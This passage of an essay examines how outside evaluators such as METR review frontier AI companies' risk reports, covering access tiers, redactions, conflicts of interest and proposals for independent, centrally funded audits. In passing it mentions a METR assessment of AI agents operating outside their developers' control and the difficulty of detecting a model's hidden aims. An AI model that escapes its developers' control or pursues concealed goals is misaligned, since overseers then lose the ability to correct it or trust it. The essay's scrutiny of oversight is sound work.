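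Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would help other companies go faster and so increase the risk. That could well be true, but deciding whether to withhold the information also requires a value judgement about whether the public's interest in knowing outweighs the danger of telling competitors. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, made that judgement itself. It also planned to publish its own analysis of the speed-up.

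### What may a reviewer judge?

In the first version of its present policy, Anthropic promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public outside reviews of its risk reports, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's later *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators need to be expert in how tests of advanced models can go wrong. They should also own no shares in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally.

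Anthropic chooses the evaluators and decides how much each can see. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

- In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge these in public.
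- In the third, they have access much like an employee's, with similar rights to publish.

Six METR staff are in the third tier, with company computers and office space, but they cannot see customers' data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, started in the first tier. Anthropic says it reserves approval at first because new evaluators need time to learn how its models operate and to build a working relationship. But this gives the company the most control over evaluators whose opinions it cannot yet predict.

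METR's reviews from October 2025 and March 2026 both focus on whether the company gave adequate information, how rigorous its analysis was, where METR disagreed, and how to reduce the risk. The May review has a similar structure. For the pilot, Anthropic also asked METR to assess the redactions, including whether they struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and society's interest in transparency. Assessing that balance requires the reviewer to make a value judgement on the public's behalf.

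These topics do not include the risk-benefit determination. Each METR review covers one threat, and none covers the section of a risk report in which Anthropic concludes that its work passes a "societal cost-benefit test". SecureBio's current review covers only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. A reviewer assigned one threat or chapter can object that the company has not shown that a risk is very low, but is not asked to judge whether the risk is too high for the benefits or whether the benefits go to the wrong people.

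METR would probably not be the right reviewer for Anthropic's benefits section, because its expertise is in testing AI models. Anthropic could ask economists, public health specialists and a panel of citizens to review it instead. Without access to trade secrets, they could still ask why the company didn't state how much weight it gave different considerations and why it considered only one alternative.

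### Who can afford to criticise?

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it reviews. However, the companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR also needs this access for its other research, and any company can withdraw it. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced the process and some of its claims.

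METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) thinks such ties would often disqualify a financial auditor. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom some banking regulators place inside banks, but banks cannot dismiss those supervisors.

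METR published the May review and called the August report inadequate, which is some evidence that it does not aim only to please Anthropic. But it accepted Anthropic's main rating every time, and nobody has compared its conclusions with those of a reviewer who had the same access and did not need to be invited back.

Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. In September 2026, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and it is paying for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. Also in September 2026, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with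 the companies they assess, control what they publish, and accept no reward that depends on their findings.

The Forum is an association of twelve evaluation organisations, and its own independence is disputed. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes how people move between these organisations, AI companies and a small group of donors. One member's chief executive, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. A follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), finds gaps in the Forum's detailed standard. The standard's employment check misses people who recently left a company or have a job offer from one, and donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

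These are mostly arguments about incentives, without evidence that a particular finding was biased. Excluding everyone who has worked at an AI company would exclude many of the people who understand the technology. But a waiting period between jobs, and disclosure of donors' investments, would sacrifice relatively little expertise.

OpenAI announced four outside assessors in November, including METR. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that the company can choose which staff some of them speak to and often has to approve their team members. Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, but the company can withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Narrowing the scope can bias an outside assessment just as it can an internal one.

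### Moving the choices elsewhere

METR's May report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took some of these choices away from the developers. METR assessed all four companies for the same period and the same threat, so none could pick the threat on which it looked best. The threat was that AI agents inside the companies might start operating outside the companies' control. METR (2026) has also argued for assessing whole companies at regular intervals instead of one model at each release, which would cover powerful models that a company uses only internally. But the four companies could still have refused to take part in the May assessment, and METR did not decide how much risk they may accept.

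*Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Miles Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, makes a more ambitious proposal. Outside auditors with secure access to confidential information would verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their systems and practices against relevant standards. Each audit would have one of four levels of assurance, which would give readers some idea of how far to trust the auditor's approval. The levels range from time-limited examinations of particular systems to continuous checks meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

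Cotra (2026), however, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature while companies make no structured, standardised claims that anyone can clearly verify or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. An auditor could check whether the invented company's estimate was really below 25 deaths and whether the tests took place, but could not check whether a risk was "very low". Stating value judgements openly would therefore make audits more useful by replacing vague assurances with claims that auditors can test.

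It also matters who appoints and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

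The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which of them mattered most. Its auditors had a legal limit to measure against, which AI evaluators lack. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also much easier than estimating the chance that a model has hidden aims, which few people are qualified to do. Still, AI companies could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign evaluators from a list. Evaluators would then have less reason to worry that one harsh report would end their access.

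The table compares the remedies by the choices each takes away from the developer.

| Remedy | Choices that move to someone else | Choices the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing the conflict of interest | None | All of them |
| Review of the developer's report | Whether the evidence supports the rating | Threats, baseline, label, acceptable risk and usually redactions |
| Embedded evaluators with METR's terms | Much of what to investigate, and what to conclude and publish | Who evaluates, what to redact, acceptable risk |
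| One assessment of several companies | Which threat and period to study, and how to compare companies | Whether to take part, acceptable risk |
| Audit against an outside standard | How much evidence is enough, and other choices the standard covers | Anything the standard leaves open |
| Evaluators assigned and paid by an independent body | Who evaluates | Acceptable risk, unless a law or standard sets it |
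| Legal limit on risk | Acceptable risk | Estimates and assumptions, unless outsiders check them |
| Public review of the risk-benefit determination | How to weigh the benefits against the risks, if the result is binding | The final decision, if the result is only advice |
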